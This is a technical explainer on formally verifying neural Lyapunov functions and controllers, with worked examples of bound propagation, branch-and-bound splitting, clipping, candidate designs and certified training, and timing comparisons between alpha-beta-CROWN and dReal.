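The verifier starts at the output, with coefficient 1, and works backwards. At each node it substitutes one of the linear bounds. If the node's coefficient is positive, it uses the lower bound. If the coefficient is negative, it uses the upper bound, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. When a node feeds into several later ones, the verifier adds up the coefficients it receives from them before going further back. At the input this leaves

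F(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in the box.

To minimise the right-hand side over the box, the verifier sets each coordinate with a positive coefficient to its smallest value and each one with a negative coefficient to its largest. If the minimum is positive, the verifier has proved F > 0 on the whole box.

The ReLU bounds require l and u for each hidden unit, which the verifier can compute by running the same procedure with that unit as the output. According to the tutorial, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

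Take the function

F(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5x + 0.1

on the interval from −1 to 1. Its true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0. With lower slopes α₁ for the first unit and α₂ for the second, the backward pass gives

F(x) ≥ (α₁ − α₂ − 0.5)x + 0.1.

If both slopes are 0, the bound is −0.5x + 0.1, which drops to −0.4 at x = 1 and so does not prove that F is positive. Splitting the interval at 0 fixes this. Neither unit changes sign on either half, so the bounds are exact. F equals 0.5x + 0.1 on the right and −1.5x + 0.1 on the left, with a minimum of 0.1 on each side. Choosing α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = 0 also works, because it makes the coefficient of x zero and proves F ≥ 0.1 without a split.

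The "alpha" in the verifier's name refers to the second remedy, in which the program improves the slopes by gradient steps, as in network training. This search can't make the proof unsound, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

Interval arithmetic is simpler but gives looser bounds, because it passes only a range of numbers from one operation to the next, without the information that two terms depend on the same x. On the interval from 0 to 1, ReLU(x) is at least 0 and −0.5x is at least −0.5, so interval arithmetic bounds F below by −0.4, as if x could be 0 in one term and 1 in the other. The backward pass adds the coefficients 1 and −0.5 before computing the bound, and gets the exact minimum, 0.1. Interval arithmetic needs three further splits to prove F > 0 on this half.

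*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interval methods often give useless bounds on large domains, and proposes using second derivatives instead. If a function's curvature never exceeds H, the function at distance r from the centre of a box lies at most Hr²/2 below its tangent plane at the centre. This bound tightens quickly as boxes shrink, but it requires a proven limit on the curvature.

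### Splitting the boxes that remain

Branch-and-bound automates the splitting. The verifier keeps a stack of unproved boxes, which at first contains only the whole domain. It takes a batch from the stack, computes a lower bound on F for each box and discards the boxes where the bound is positive. It cuts each remaining box in two and puts the halves on the stack. The proof is complete when the stack is empty. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once because the calculations for different boxes are independent.

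Cutting the longest side is the simplest rule, but it can waste effort on a coordinate that hardly affects F. The tutorial usually favours cutting the side with the largest value of |aᵢ| times length, where aᵢ is that coordinate's coefficient in the linear lower bound. If the bound is 10x₁ + 0.1x₂ and the sides are 0.5 and 4 long, the scores are 5 and 0.4, so the verifier cuts the shorter side. Yang and colleagues also changed the rule to favour cuts through the equilibrium, where F is close to zero and the bounds have to be tightest.

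The verifier first runs the usual gradient search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes one bound for the whole domain, which is sometimes enough. Otherwise, it splits the domain into smaller boxes and continues to look for counterexamples inside them.

In exact arithmetic, the loop ends unless the minimum of F is exactly zero. If F is positive everywhere, it stays above some positive number, and the error of the linear bounds eventually falls below that number as the boxes shrink. If F is negative at some state, it is negative throughout a small box around that state, so the search eventually finds a state where F is negative.

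For a Lyapunov condition, the minimum is at most zero because the expression is zero at the equilibrium. Like dReal, the verifier therefore needs an excluded neighbourhood or a tolerance. The tutorial's first example accepts a violation of up to 10⁻⁶, so passing that check is slightly weaker than satisfying the Lyapunov condition. In *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, Liu (2026) avoids both by proving the decrease near the origin with a separate algebraic bound and using the solver only for the outer region.

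The same loop can minimise a function. The gradient search provides the lowest value found so far, and the verifier discards every box whose lower bound is above that value. *GEAR* (2026) uses this combination of linear bound propagation and graphics processors to build a general solver for nonlinear optimisation.

### Conditions joined by "or"

V has to decrease only inside the sublevel set being certified, but the verifier works on boxes, so it checks that at each point either V decreases or V is above the threshold. On each box, it computes lower bounds on the decrease in V and on V minus the threshold, and discards the box once either bound is positive.

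For example, take x' = −x + x³ with V = x² and a threshold of 0.8. The two parts are 2x²(1 − x²) > 0 and x² − 0.8 > 0. On the interval from 0.8 to 1.2, neither part holds everywhere, although at least one of them holds at each state. Suppose that the verifier splits at 1 and then at 0.9, and that its bounds are exact:

| Interval | Smallest value of 2x²(1 − x²) | Smallest value of x² − 0.8 | Which part holds |
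|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.31 | −0.16 | V decreases |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0 | 0.01 | V is above the threshold |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | −1.27 | 0.2 | V is above the threshold |

Conditions joined by "and" are simpler, since the verifier can put each one on the stack as a separate task. Any combination of "and" and "or" can be rewritten as a list of "or" conditions that must all hold. This covers many dReal queries. The tutorial describes an interface that runs existing dReal scripts after a change to the import line.

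### Splitting on hidden units

An image classifier has thousands of inputs, too many to split one by one. Verifiers for such networks split on hidden units instead, as mixed-integer solvers do, and fix the sign of one unit's input in each copy of the problem. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that this may not improve the bound by itself, because bound propagation treats each unit separately and doesn't carry the new assumption through the network.

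The earlier example shows the difficulty. Suppose the verifier assumes that the first unit's input, x, is at least zero. Then ReLU(x) = x, and with α₂ = 0 the bound is F ≥ 0.5x + 0.1. But the verifier still minimises this bound over the whole interval from −1 to 1 and gets −0.4 at x = −1, which the assumption excludes.

The "beta" in the verifier's name refers to the solution. In this copy x ≥ 0, so subtracting βx for some β ≥ 0 can only lower F, and

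F(x) ≥ F(x) − βx ≥ (0.5 − β)x + 0.1.

With β = 0.5, the bound is 0.1 on the whole interval. The program adjusts β and the slopes together by gradient steps. The tutorial recommends splitting the states in control problems, because most have few state variables.

### Gradients and products in continuous time

In continuous time, the decrease condition contains V' = ∇V·g, so the verifier has to bound the gradient of V. It extends the computation graph with nodes that calculate the gradient by the chain rule, then propagates bounds through the larger graph as before.

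For a tanh network, some of these nodes compute the derivative of tanh, which is 1 − tanh². Li and colleagues bounded this bell-shaped derivative directly with chords and tangents, because they found that combining the existing rules for tanh and for squares gave bounds that were too loose. They did the same for the sigmoid function.

The products are harder to deal with. Each component of the gradient multiplies a component of the dynamics, and the McCormick bounds treat the two factors as if they could vary independently. Consider the slow spiral from the first section, x₁' = −0.1x₁ + x₂ and x₂' = −x₁ − 0.1x₂, with V = x₁² + x₂². Its rate of change is

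V' = 2x₁·(x₂ − 0.1x₁) + 2x₂·(−x₁ − 0.1x₂).

Multiplying this out cancels the terms 2x₁x₂ and −2x₁x₂ and leaves V' = −0.2(x₁² + x₂²). On the square where both coordinates lie between 0.5 and 1.5, V' is at most −0.1. But a verifier that bounds the two products separately loses the cancellation. At the centre of the square, V' is −0.4, but the McCormick bound for each product is 0.55 too high. The best upper bound the verifier can get is therefore +0.7, so it has to split the square even though V decreases everywhere on it.

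Halving the sides of the square divides this error by four. Far from the origin, this is enough, but V' also shrinks by a factor of four when the distance to the origin halves, so boxes closer to it have to be smaller. If V is a neural network, its gradient contains more products, one for each additional layer. Li and colleagues say these multiplications are the main reason their proofs don't extend to higher dimensions.

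Even after training against counterexamples, small violations can remain near the lower and upper thresholds of V between which the decrease must hold. Earlier methods found workable thresholds by bisection, with a full verification run for each attempt. Li and colleagues instead adjust the thresholds during a single run. The verifier looks for a counterexample in the box with the worst bound and, if it finds one, moves the nearer threshold just past it. This only shrinks the region to be proved, so every box already proved remains valid.

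### How the timings compare with dReal

Li and colleagues timed both solvers on candidates from their Zubov-guided training:

| System | State variables | dReal | alpha-beta-CROWN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.94 s | 9,966 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.94 s | 434 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.64 s | 406 |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.00 s | 120 |
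| Path tracking, weak steering | 2 | 142 s | 3.67 s | 39 |
| Path tracking, strong steering | 2 | 114 s | 3.77 s | 30 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | no result | 76,443 s | – |
| Planar quadrotor, invariance only | 6 | no result reported | 209,504 s | – |

Their abstract gives a speedup of 40 to 10,000 times, but the smallest ratio in their results is 30, and the largest comes from a single system. Liu, who was not involved in developing alpha-beta-CROWN, found smaller differences on two other planar systems. dReal ran as 48 parallel jobs, and alpha-beta-CROWN ran on one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. A model of two connected electrical generators took 1,045 seconds with dReal and 20 with alpha-beta-CROWN, a ratio of 51. A system built around the cubic example of Liu and Fitzsimmons took 346 and 53 seconds, a ratio of 6.5.

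Alpha-beta-CROWN was faster in all eight planar comparisons, so it is the better default for neural candidates like these. But none of the comparisons shows how much of the speedup comes from the tighter bounds and how much from the graphics processor.

The last two rows of the table matter more for robotics. The cart-pole has only two more state variables than the pendulum, yet its proof took 21 hours, compared with 4 seconds for the pendulum. The quadrotor run took 58 hours, even though it covered only states with V between 0.2 and 0.20001. Yang and colleagues' quadrotor proof took 1.1 hours. Their discrete-time condition contains no gradient of V, but the controllers and regions also differed, so the two runs don't show how much time the products add.

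### Why splitting is expensive, and how clipping helps

As with a grid of samples, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. If the bounds become tight enough only after every side has been halved four times, the verifier needs 256 boxes for two state variables and about 17 million for six. Choosing carefully which axis to split avoids many of these splits, but growth is still exponential in the worst case.

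Some properties add dimensions to the domain. If a disturbance such as wind acts on the system, the verifier has to treat it as an extra input and may also have to split the disturbance's range. The tutorial's condition for proving that nearby trajectories approach each other compares two states at once, which doubles the number of dimensions.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of splits by reusing bounds that the verifier would otherwise throw away. A linear lower bound that is not positive on a whole box is often positive on part of it, and the verifier doesn't have to examine that part again. In the running example, the failed bound −0.5x + 0.1 is positive for x < 0.2, so only the interval from 0.2 to 1 remains. Neither ReLU unit changes sign there, so F = 0.5x + 0.1 is at least 0.2, which completes the proof without a split.

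In higher dimensions, the unproved part is usually not a box. If the bound on the unit square is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, the unproved part is a triangle in one corner. "Relaxed clipping" replaces the triangle with the smallest box around it, a square with sides of 0.5. This takes very little computation, but half of the square is already proved. "Complete clipping" keeps the triangle's slanted edge and uses it to tighten the ranges l and u of the hidden units.

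Tightening one range under one such constraint is a small linear program. Zhou and colleagues reduce it to a search for a single multiplier, like β above, and find the exact solution by sorting a short list of candidate values. For several constraints, they adjust one multiplier at a time. In their test, one round of these adjustments took 0.0028 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi, stopped after ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and reached similar accuracy.

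The effect on total time varies a lot:

| Task | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov conditions from a verifier competition | 115 s, 142 million boxes | 99 s, 92 million | 84 s, 5.3 million |
| Aircraft collision avoidance networks | 281 s, 7.2 million | 151 s, 3.1 million | 169 s, 1.5 million |
| Networks used in computer systems | 1,581 s, 4.4 million | 1,194 s, 2.7 million | 2,846 s, 2.1 million |
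| Planar quadrotor | no proof in 3 days | 209,504 s, 2.6 billion | 78,818 s, 1.1 billion |
| Planar quadrotor, larger region | no proof in 3 days | no proof in 3 days | 104,614 s |

On the Lyapunov conditions, complete clipping removed 96% of the boxes but cut the running time by only 27%, because each remaining box took longer to process. On the computer-systems networks, it made verification slower. It helps most on the hardest problems, where the number of boxes would otherwise become unmanageable. The 209,504 seconds for relaxed clipping on the quadrotor exactly matches the time Li and colleagues report, so this is probably the same run. If so, the 78,818 seconds is also for a proof of invariance only.

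Clipping is now part of alpha-beta-CROWN, which Zhou and colleagues say won the international competition for neural-network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2025. Other extensions add cutting planes, linear inequalities relating several hidden units that exclude combinations of values the separate bounds allow.

These improvements delay the exponential growth but don't remove it. The 2.6 billion boxes for the quadrotor correspond to a uniform grid with about 37 cells along each of its six axes. At the same resolution, a quadrotor with twelve state variables would need about 7 × 10¹⁸ cells, and checking them at the speed of that run would take about 17 million years. Liu reached the limit with a ten-dimensional system and sampled about a million random states. Roughly half lay in the proposed region of attraction, and V decreased at every one of those. Liu reports this as numerical evidence,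 not a certificate, because verification in such dimensions remains difficult for both dReal and alpha-beta-CROWN.

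## Choosing the form of the candidate so that it can be verified

Before training, the designer must choose formulas for V and the controller, and the learner then adjusts only their weights. A well-chosen formula satisfies some of the required inequalities for any weights, so the verifier can skip those inequalities. It also reduces the computation needed to check the rest, but it may exclude some valid certificates.

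### Conditions that hold for any weights

Yang and colleagues build V in one of two ways. Let x* be the equilibrium, φ an ordinary network with one output, R a trainable matrix, I the identity matrix and ε a small positive constant. Then V is either

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁

or the quadratic form

V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀ(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*),

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Both are zero at x*. For any nonzero vector y,

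yᵀ(εI + RᵀR)y = ε‖y‖² + ‖Ry‖² > 0,

so the quadratic form is positive away from x*. It also follows that the matrix never sends a nonzero vector to zero, so the first V is positive there too.

The matrix term is necessary because, with two state variables, φ usually equals φ(x*) along a whole curve through the equilibrium, so |φ(x) − φ(x*)| is zero all along it. Dawson and colleagues describe a similar construction, V = ω(x)ᵀω(x), where ω is a network with several outputs. This ensures that V is never negative but not that it is zero at the equilibrium, so they still need a loss term to push V to zero there.

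The absolute values make V non-differentiable at some points. This is not a problem in discrete time, where the decrease condition compares two values of V, but in continuous time the condition contains the gradient of V. A smooth alternative is V = ‖ω(x) − ω(x*)‖² + ε‖x − x*‖², which is zero at x* and positive elsewhere for the same reasons.

These constructions give up little expressiveness. *Learning Neural Maximal Lyapunov Functions on SO(n)* (2026) recalls a proof that a closely related form can approximate any Lyapunov function on a bounded region, except in a neighbourhood of the origin. That form is V = ‖ψ(x) − ψ(0)‖ + α‖x‖, where ψ is a network and α > 0 is a constant.

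The controller can have guarantees of this kind as well. Yang and colleagues use

π(x) = clamp(φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*),

where φ is now the controller's network, u* is the input that holds the system at its equilibrium, and clamp replaces any value outside the motor's limits by the nearest limit. The output always respects the limits. At x* the two network terms cancel, leaving u*, which clamp does not change because it lies within the limits. The target is therefore an equilibrium of the closed loop, a property that Chang and colleagues' released code lost in the path-following task. Clamp is also a combination of two ReLU units, so it fits into a mixed-integer program.

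For limits of −c and c, Li and colleagues use the smooth version

u = c·tanh(φ(x) − φ(x*) + tanh⁻¹(u*/c)).

This requires u* to lie strictly between the limits, and the controller can approach full force but never reach it. The argument of tanh has to be about 2.65 for the controller to apply 99% of c. A controller that must switch abruptly between full force in opposite directions therefore needs large weights, which make it harder to verify.

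If the controller sees only some measurements y = h(x), it also needs an observer, which maintains an estimate x̂ of the state. Yang and colleagues predict the next estimate from the dynamics and add the correction φ(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ(x̂, 0), where φ is a third network. If the estimate is exactly right, the measurement matches the prediction, the correction is zero, and the next estimate is right too. The verifier still has to prove that a wrong estimate improves, and it has to do so over the state and the estimation error together, which doubles the number of variables.

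### Avoiding a second minimum

A function can be positive everywhere except the origin and still fail as a certificate. *PolarNet* gives the example V = x² + sin²(πx), whose slope is zero near x = 0.56 and x = 0.90 as well as at the origin. The time derivative V' is the slope times the velocity, so it is zero at those states and no controller can make it negative.

Training can also produce a controller that drives the state to the wrong point. A controller that moves downhill on this V takes the state from 0.6 to a local minimum at 0.90, where it stays. The loss max(0, V') is zero there, so training on that state changes nothing. Requiring a margin or adding counterexamples helps, but *PolarNet* reports that these measures do not always remove the problem.

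Its remedy is V = ‖Ψ(x)‖², where Ψ is a smooth network with a smooth inverse and Ψ(0) = 0. The gradient of V is 2JᵀΨ(x), where J is the matrix of derivatives of Ψ. J is invertible, so the gradient is zero only where Ψ(x) = 0, which happens only at the origin.

To make Ψ invertible, each layer splits its input into two parts, a and b, and outputs a unchanged together with e^(s(a))·b + t(a), where s and t are networks. To recover b, one subtracts t(a) from the second output and divides by e^(s(a)). *PolarNet* proves that every asymptotically stable equilibrium has a Lyapunov function with a single critical point, so restricting candidates to such functions rules out no system. But each layer multiplies b by e^(s(a)), and bound propagation handles products badly, so this form may slow verification even though it makes training easier.

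Input-convex networks also avoid extra minima. Their activation functions are convex and never decrease, and the weights between hidden layers are non-negative, which makes the output g(x) a convex function of the state. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) names them, along with plain tanh networks, as a standard choice for Lyapunov functions. If g is differentiable, we can set

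V(x) = g(x) − g(0) − ∇g(0)·x + ε‖x‖².

A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so V is at least ε‖x‖², and the only critical point of V is the origin. Finding the smallest value of V on a face of the box is a convex problem, but the decrease condition generally isn't convex because it also involves the dynamics.

The drawback is that every sublevel set of V is convex, so none can closely fit a banana-shaped region of attraction. V also couldn't represent H = r²·e^(−5 sin 2θ), the Lyapunov function that Liu and Fitzsimmons used for their cubic system. Each sublevel set of H consists of two long lobes joined at the origin by a waist about 1/150 as wide as the set is long.

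### Matching the formula to the verifier

Each verifier accepts some formulas more readily than others:

| Form of V | Suitable verifiers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | All of them, if the closed loop also fits | The sublevel sets are ellipsoids |
| Polynomial of higher degree | Sum-of-squares programming, Z3 | The number of terms grows steeply with the degree |
| ReLU or leaky ReLU network | Mixed-integer programming, bound propagation | V has no gradient at its kinks |
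| tanh or sigmoid network | dReal, bound propagation | There is no exact piecewise-linear or polynomial encoding |

Peruffo and colleagues chose polynomial activation functions so that the trained network could be given to an SMT solver as a polynomial. They divided each hidden layer into groups and raised the outputs of each group to a different power. Stacking such layers multiplies the degrees, so two layers of degree three produce a polynomial of degree nine. In six variables, that polynomial can have 5,005 terms, compared with 84 at degree three. They therefore alternated polynomial layers with linear ones, which add depth without raising the degree. They found that the linear layers made training more reliable, although these layers don't enlarge the set of functions the network can represent.

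A candidate's coefficients may also affect how easily it can be verified. For comparison with their own method, Peruffo and colleagues generated barrier certificates with the sum-of-squares package SOSTOOLS, which found candidates for five of their eight systems. Z3 proved one, refuted another and exceeded the 60-second limit on the other three. They attribute this to coefficients of very different sizes with many decimal places. Their own candidates for those three systems passed, but these were linear, while the SOSTOOLS candidates could have degree up to four, so the lower degree may explain the difference just as well.

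For ReLU networks, the main constraint is size. In 2022, Dawson and colleagues put the practical limit for mixed-integer verifiers at fewer than 200 units. Bound propagation can handle larger networks.

### How size and dimension affect verification time

An exact verifier for ReLU networks may have to visit every linear region that matters to the property. One hidden layer of m units divides an n-dimensional state space into at most

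C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of m:

| Units | 2 state variables | 4 state variables | 6 state variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 137 | 2,517 | 14,893 |
| 48 | 1,177 | 213,053 | 14.2 million |

Tripling the width multiplies the maximum by about 9 in two dimensions and by about 950 in six. A network narrow enough to verify for a pendulum can therefore be far too wide to verify for a drone.

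In *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023), the logarithm of the running time depended most on the number of state variables, and also on the number of hidden layers. The paper suggests that loose interval bounds may partly explain the effect of depth. Ren and colleagues found that listing the regions took far longer than checking the inequalities in them, so a barrier certificate with fewer regions shortens the slower step.

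Even very simple candidates can take much longer to verify as the number of state variables grows. Peruffo and colleagues used the same two-unit network, which represents only linear functions, for systems with four, six and eight state variables. One check with Z3 took an average of 0.66, 0.67 and 32 seconds, respectively.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares a purely linear network of ten units with networks that have one or two nonlinear layers. Polynomial and non-polynomial dynamics required the deeper networks, although these had only eight and five hidden units.

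Yang and colleagues used neural Lyapunov functions, with layers of 16, 16 and 8 units, only for systems with two state variables. For the six-dimensional planar quadrotor, they used a quadratic Lyapunov function V and a controller with two layers of eight units. They say quadratic functions are often easier to train and interpret, while neural ones are more expressive. For difficult systems, it therefore makes sense to try a quadratic V first and switch to a network only if the certified region is too small.

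### Keeping the weights small

A network with few units can still be hard to verify if its output changes steeply. Yang and colleagues add the sum of the absolute values of all weights to the training loss, which tends to lower the network's Lipschitz constant.

If no activation function has a slope above 1, each output of a layer changes by at most the largest change in the layer's inputs times its largest row sum of absolute weights. The product of these largest row sums over all layers is therefore a Lipschitz constant for the network. With three layers, reducing each largest row sum from 4 to 2 lowers this constant from 64 to 8. If a verifier needs boxes whose sides are inversely proportional to the constant, it then needs 64 times fewer boxes in two dimensions and about 260,000 times fewer in six. Bound propagation uses more information than this constant, so the actual reduction may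 be quite different.

The penalty on V's Lipschitz constant helps only if it makes V less steep relative to the margin by which V decreases. Multiplying V by 1/10 divides the Lipschitz constant by ten, but it also divides the decrease by ten, so it doesn't help. Yang and colleagues don't report a comparison without the penalty, so its effect on verification time is unknown.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* builds the limit into the layers instead, so it holds for any weights. Limits on the control input still put kinks in the decrease condition, and a bound based on second derivatives does not directly apply at those kinks.

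### Requiring a decrease only where it is needed

The choice of region can matter as much as the choice of V. The older method, which Chang and colleagues use, is to prove that V decreases throughout a box B and then take the largest sublevel set of V inside B.

Yang and colleagues certify the set S of states in B with V(x) < ρ. Write x⁺ for the state after one step, and choose a constant κ between 0 and 1. For every x in S, they require two things:

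- V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x);
- x⁺ lies in B.

The first makes V(x⁺) less than ρ, and with the second it ensures that x⁺ is back in S. The argument repeats at every step, so after k steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵏ times its starting value. V therefore tends to zero, and the state converges to the equilibrium.

For the verifier, this is an "or" condition to check at every state in the box: either V(x) ≥ ρ, or both requirements hold.

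Their example has two state variables, the dynamics x⁺ = x + 0.1u, the controller u = −x and V = xᵀx. Let B be the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and κ = 0.1. Each step gives x⁺ = 0.9x, so V falls to 0.81V, which is below the required 0.9V.

The older method certifies the largest sublevel set inside the square. The smallest value of V on the border is 1, so this set is the unit disc, with area π (about 3.14). For the new condition we can choose ρ = 2.1. V is at most 2 on the square, so S is the whole square. 0.9x never leaves it, so the certified area is 4.

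The gain is only 27% in this example, but in six dimensions the corresponding ball fills 8% of the box, so the new condition would certify about twelve times the volume.

The gain is smaller if the system rotates. Suppose each step turns the state by 45 degrees and scales it by 0.9. The corner (1, 1) then moves to (0, 1.27), outside the square. The condition holds only up to ρ = 1/0.81, or about 1.23, and S is the part of a disc of radius 1.11 that lies inside the square, with an area of about 3.59. The requirement that x⁺ stays in B prevents a larger, false claim here. It also closes the gap in the older discrete-time proofs, where a single step could jump over the border.

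If the condition holds for some ρ, it holds for every smaller one, so Yang and colleagues can find the largest such ρ by bisection. They prefer a small box with a relatively large S, because a larger box takes more work to verify.

In continuous time, a trajectory can leave the box only by crossing a face. Li and colleagues' tutorial therefore replaces the second requirement with the condition that the velocity must not point outwards on any part of a face where V is at most the chosen threshold. For the slow spiral x₁' = −0.1x₁ + x₂, x₂' = −x₁ − 0.1x₂ with V = x₁² + x₂², the velocity points outwards on the right-hand side of the square wherever x₂ > 0.1. The threshold can therefore be at most 1.01, which gives a region barely larger than the unit disc.

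The tutorial extends the discrete-time condition to disturbances. If a disturbance can add at most v to V in each step, then V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + v. The right-hand side is at most ρ whenever V(x) ≤ ρ and v ≤ κρ, so the state stays in the set if it also stays in the box. For example, if x⁺ = 0.9x + w with |w| ≤ 0.05, V = |x| and κ = 0.1, then v = 0.05 and the smallest ρ that works is 0.5. The state need not converge to the origin, since a constant disturbance of 0.05 can hold it at 0.5.

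### The equilibrium itself

Even with the right region, the condition is hardest to check near the equilibrium, where the decrease in V tends to zero. The form of V affects how close to the equilibrium the condition can be verified. For x⁺ = 0.9x, the function V = x² falls by 0.19x² in one step, and V = |x| falls by 0.1|x|. The decrease exceeds a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ beyond |x| = 0.0023 for V = x² and beyond |x| = 0.00001 for V = |x|. In discrete time, the kinked function can therefore be verified closer to the equilibrium.

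The simplest remedy is to exclude a small ball or box around the equilibrium, but the proof then doesn't cover what happens inside. For example, for the system x' = x(0.01 − x²) with V = x², V' is negative wherever |x| > 0.1. A check that excludes |x| ≤ 0.11 therefore succeeds, even though the origin is unstable and every trajectory that starts elsewhere converges to 0.1 or −0.1.

The shape of the excluded region matters too. Suppose V = x₁² + 100x₂² and the excluded region is a disc of radius r around the origin. A trajectory can enter the disc at (r, 0), where V = r², and leave it at (0, r), where V = 100r². From there it may travel as far as x₁ = 10r without V increasing outside the disc. The proof therefore confines the trajectory only to the smallest sublevel set of V that contains the disc, which here extends ten times as far along the x₁-axis as the disc does.

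Li and colleagues exclude a sublevel set from the start. They choose two levels c₁ < c₂ and prove that V decreases in the band between them and that the condition on the faces of the box holds. In their tutorial's version, V' ≤ −κV throughout the band, with κ > 0. V then falls at least exponentially there, so a trajectory from the outer set reaches the inner one within ln(c₂/c₁)/κ units of time, or about 92 units for c₂ = 1, c₁ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.1. The trajectory can't return to the band, because V is decreasing at the inner border.

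The proof requires V to be positive only in the band, and it does not require V(0) = 0. Li and colleagues can therefore use a plain network with a sigmoid output. Its value at the equilibrium is small but not exactly zero, and they set c₁ just above that value.

Someone still has to check that the inner set is small and lies around the equilibrium. If V has another minimum below c₁, the inner set has a second piece around that minimum, and trajectories may end up there. One way to rule this out is to verify that V > c₁ everywhere in the box outside a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

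A band proof is often good enough for a robot, since sensors and motors have limited precision anyway. To prove actual convergence, one needs a separate argument for the inner region, and the form of V can supply it. Liu multiplies a known local Lyapunov function V₀ by a positive network term:

V(x) = V₀(x)·e^(G(x)), with G(x) = φ(x) − φ(0).

Near the origin, G is close to zero and V behaves like V₀. For x' = −x and V₀ = x²,

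V' = −x²·e^(G(x))·(2 + x·G'(x)),

where G'(x) is the slope of G. If this slope is never above 10 in absolute value, V' is negative for 0 < |x| < 0.2, whatever else the network does. The solver then only has to check the states farther out.

Liu proves that the same argument works whenever a stable homogeneous system dominates the dynamics near the equilibrium. If the linear approximation is stable, V₀ can be its quadratic Lyapunov function. Otherwise, someone first has to find and verify a suitable V₀. Apart from this, the form restricts expressiveness little, since for any closed and bounded part of the region of attraction, some network of this form certifies a set that contains it. Small weights help here too, because a gentler slope enlarges the neighbourhood that the algebra covers.

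## Training on the verifier's own bounds

The planar quadrotor controller of Yang and colleagues took 1.1 hours to verify, and a version that received only sensor readings took 8.9 hours. Training on counterexamples had lowered the violation at individual states, but the verifier has to bound the violation over whole boxes of states, and those bounds can stay loose even when no state violates the condition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on the bounds. This approach, called certified training, comes from work on image classifiers, where each box is a tiny neighbourhood of one image. A Lyapunov condition has to hold on a much larger domain, so they combine certified training with splitting the domain into smaller boxes.

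### One function, many bounds

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still get different bounds. Let E(x) be the violation, which must be at most zero at every state, and suppose a network computes it as

E(x) = w·[ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x] − 0.1, with w ≥ 0.

The bracket is always zero, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. So E(x) = −0.1 for every x and w. There is no counterexample, and training at sampled states never changes w, because w has no effect on the value at any state.

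The bound does depend on w. On the interval from −1 to 1, bound propagation gives an upper bound of w/2 − 0.1 on E, even with the best choice of slopes. For w = 4 this is 1.9, so the verifier can't prove the condition without splitting. For w = 0.2 or less, it succeeds immediately.

Gradient descent on the bound finds such a w. The derivative of the bound with respect to w is ½, so with a step size of 1, each step lowers w by 0.5, and w goes from 4 to 0 in eight steps while the function stays the same.

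A single cut at x = 0 would also settle this example, since neither unit changes sign on either half. But the units of a larger network switch on and off along many surfaces, and cutting a six-dimensional domain around all of them can take millions of boxes.

Training on a bound requires its gradient with respect to the network's weights. Bound propagation provides this gradient because it consists of differentiable operations. Li and colleagues consider this a practical advantage over solvers like dReal.

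### A training set made of boxes

A single bound for the whole domain would be far too loose to guide training, so Shi and colleagues train on a set D of non-overlapping boxes that cover the domain. The set starts as a coarse grid with about as many boxes as a training batch holds.

For each box b, the learner computes two numbers. Ē(b) is a guaranteed upper bound on the violation anywhere in b, and E(a(b)) is the violation at a(b), the worst state that a short gradient search finds in b. The loss is

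L = (1/|D|) Σ [max(0, Ē(b) + ε) + λ·max(0, E(a(b)) + ε)] + L_size,

where the sum runs over all boxes, ε is a small margin and λ is a weight.

The violation E, as used by Yang and colleagues, counts only states in the sublevel set V < ρ. If the bound Ē(b) ≤ 0, the condition holds throughout the box b. The falsification term removes most counterexamples early on and still provides a useful signal in boxes where the bound is too loose.

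L_size keeps the sublevel set from shrinking to nothing. The learner draws random states from the domain and, while too few of them have V < ρ, penalises those with V above ρ − ε. Yang and colleagues instead used a linear-quadratic regulator to choose the states their region should contain, so they needed an existing controller. They also started training from one, whereas all networks in the 2024 version of the certified-training paper started from random weights.

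After each pass through the data, the learner halves every box with Ē(b) > 0. It tries a cut along each coordinate and keeps the one with the lowest total loss over the two halves. If later weight changes undo the proof for a box, the learner splits that box too.

The loss never reaches zero if the sublevel set contains any states, because E can't be negative where V < ρ. A proved box in that region still contributes at least ε. The share of proved boxes, which Shi and colleagues track, is a better measure of progress.

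Some boxes usually remain unproved at the end of training. Alpha-beta-CROWN then takes the training boxes as its starting partition and splits further where necessary. Reusing the boxes is sound as long as they cover the whole domain and every bound is computed for the final weights.

### Results on the planar quadrotor

The revised 2026 version of the paper compares certified training with the counterexample-guided training of Yang and colleagues:

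| Controller receives | Verification after counterexample-guided training | Verification after certified training | Increase in certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16 times |
| Sensor readings | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times |

In the six-dimensional space of the full state, a region with 16 times the volume is about 1.6 times as wide in each direction. With sensor readings, the volume also includes the errors in the estimated state, so the two increases aren't directly comparable.

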